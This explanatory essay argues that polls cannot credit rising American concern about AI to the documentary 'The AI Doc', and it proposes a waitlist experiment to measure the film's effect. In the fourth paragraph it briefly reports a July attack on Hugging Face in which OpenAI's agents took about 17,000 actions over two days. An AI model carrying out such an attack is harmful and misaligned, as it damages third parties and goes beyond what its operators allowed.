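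### Why polls can't credit one film

Most Americans were worried about AI in the autumn of 2026. In "Most adults think AI is developing too fast" (AP-NORC, October 2026), 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. "No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI" (Our World in Data, November 2026) reports that 73% of people in a September Quinnipiac poll were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

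People were worried about AI long before *The AI Doc* arrived on Netflix that September, so their concern can't simply be credited to the film. Polls cited in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* consistently found more concern than excitement, although many people felt both equally. Trippenbach and colleagues reported in November 2025 that about 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI. Those polls asked different questions from Quinnipiac's, so the gap between 60% and 73% doesn't measure a rise. Polls can show change only if they ask similar groups the same question in the same way.

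The film's cinema audience was also too small to move a national poll directly. America has about 270 million adults, so even if all 100,000 ticket-buyers had changed an answer because of the film, the result would have moved by only about 0.04 percentage points. Two million Netflix viewers who all changed their minds would add about 0.7 points. Both shifts are smaller than the margin of error in a typical poll of 1,000 people, which is about three points.

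A film can influence people who never see it, through news coverage, conversations or a politician who watches it. But other events in the same months could also have influenced them. One was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents took about 17,000 actions over two days, as Pozirekides reports. Another was Netflix's documentary about the attack. People were also using better AI at work and hearing about possible job losses.

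Even if polls jumped right after the film's release, the film would be only one of several possible causes. News events have shifted public attention before. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several well-publicised warnings, then rose in August 2025 when newspapers reported suicides connected with chatbots. The share of Americans who name AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction had been rising since 2023, before the film existed.

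A study with a waiting list would measure the film's effect better than a poll asking people whether they have seen it, because worried people are more likely to watch it. It would also cost much less than a national poll. The Center for Humane Technology already asks its supporters to host screenings. A host with 200 volunteers could invite a random half this month and the rest next month, then ask everyone the same questions just before the second screening.

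Comparing people who had seen the film a month earlier with similar people still waiting to see it would show which effects had lasted. The questions should include "Why couldn't engineers just give the AI good goals?" as well as "How worried are you?" To measure action, the host could give each group a different link to the Center for Humane Technology's campaign and compare sign-ups before the second screening. With two hundred people, the host could detect only a fairly large effect, but several hosts could combine their results.
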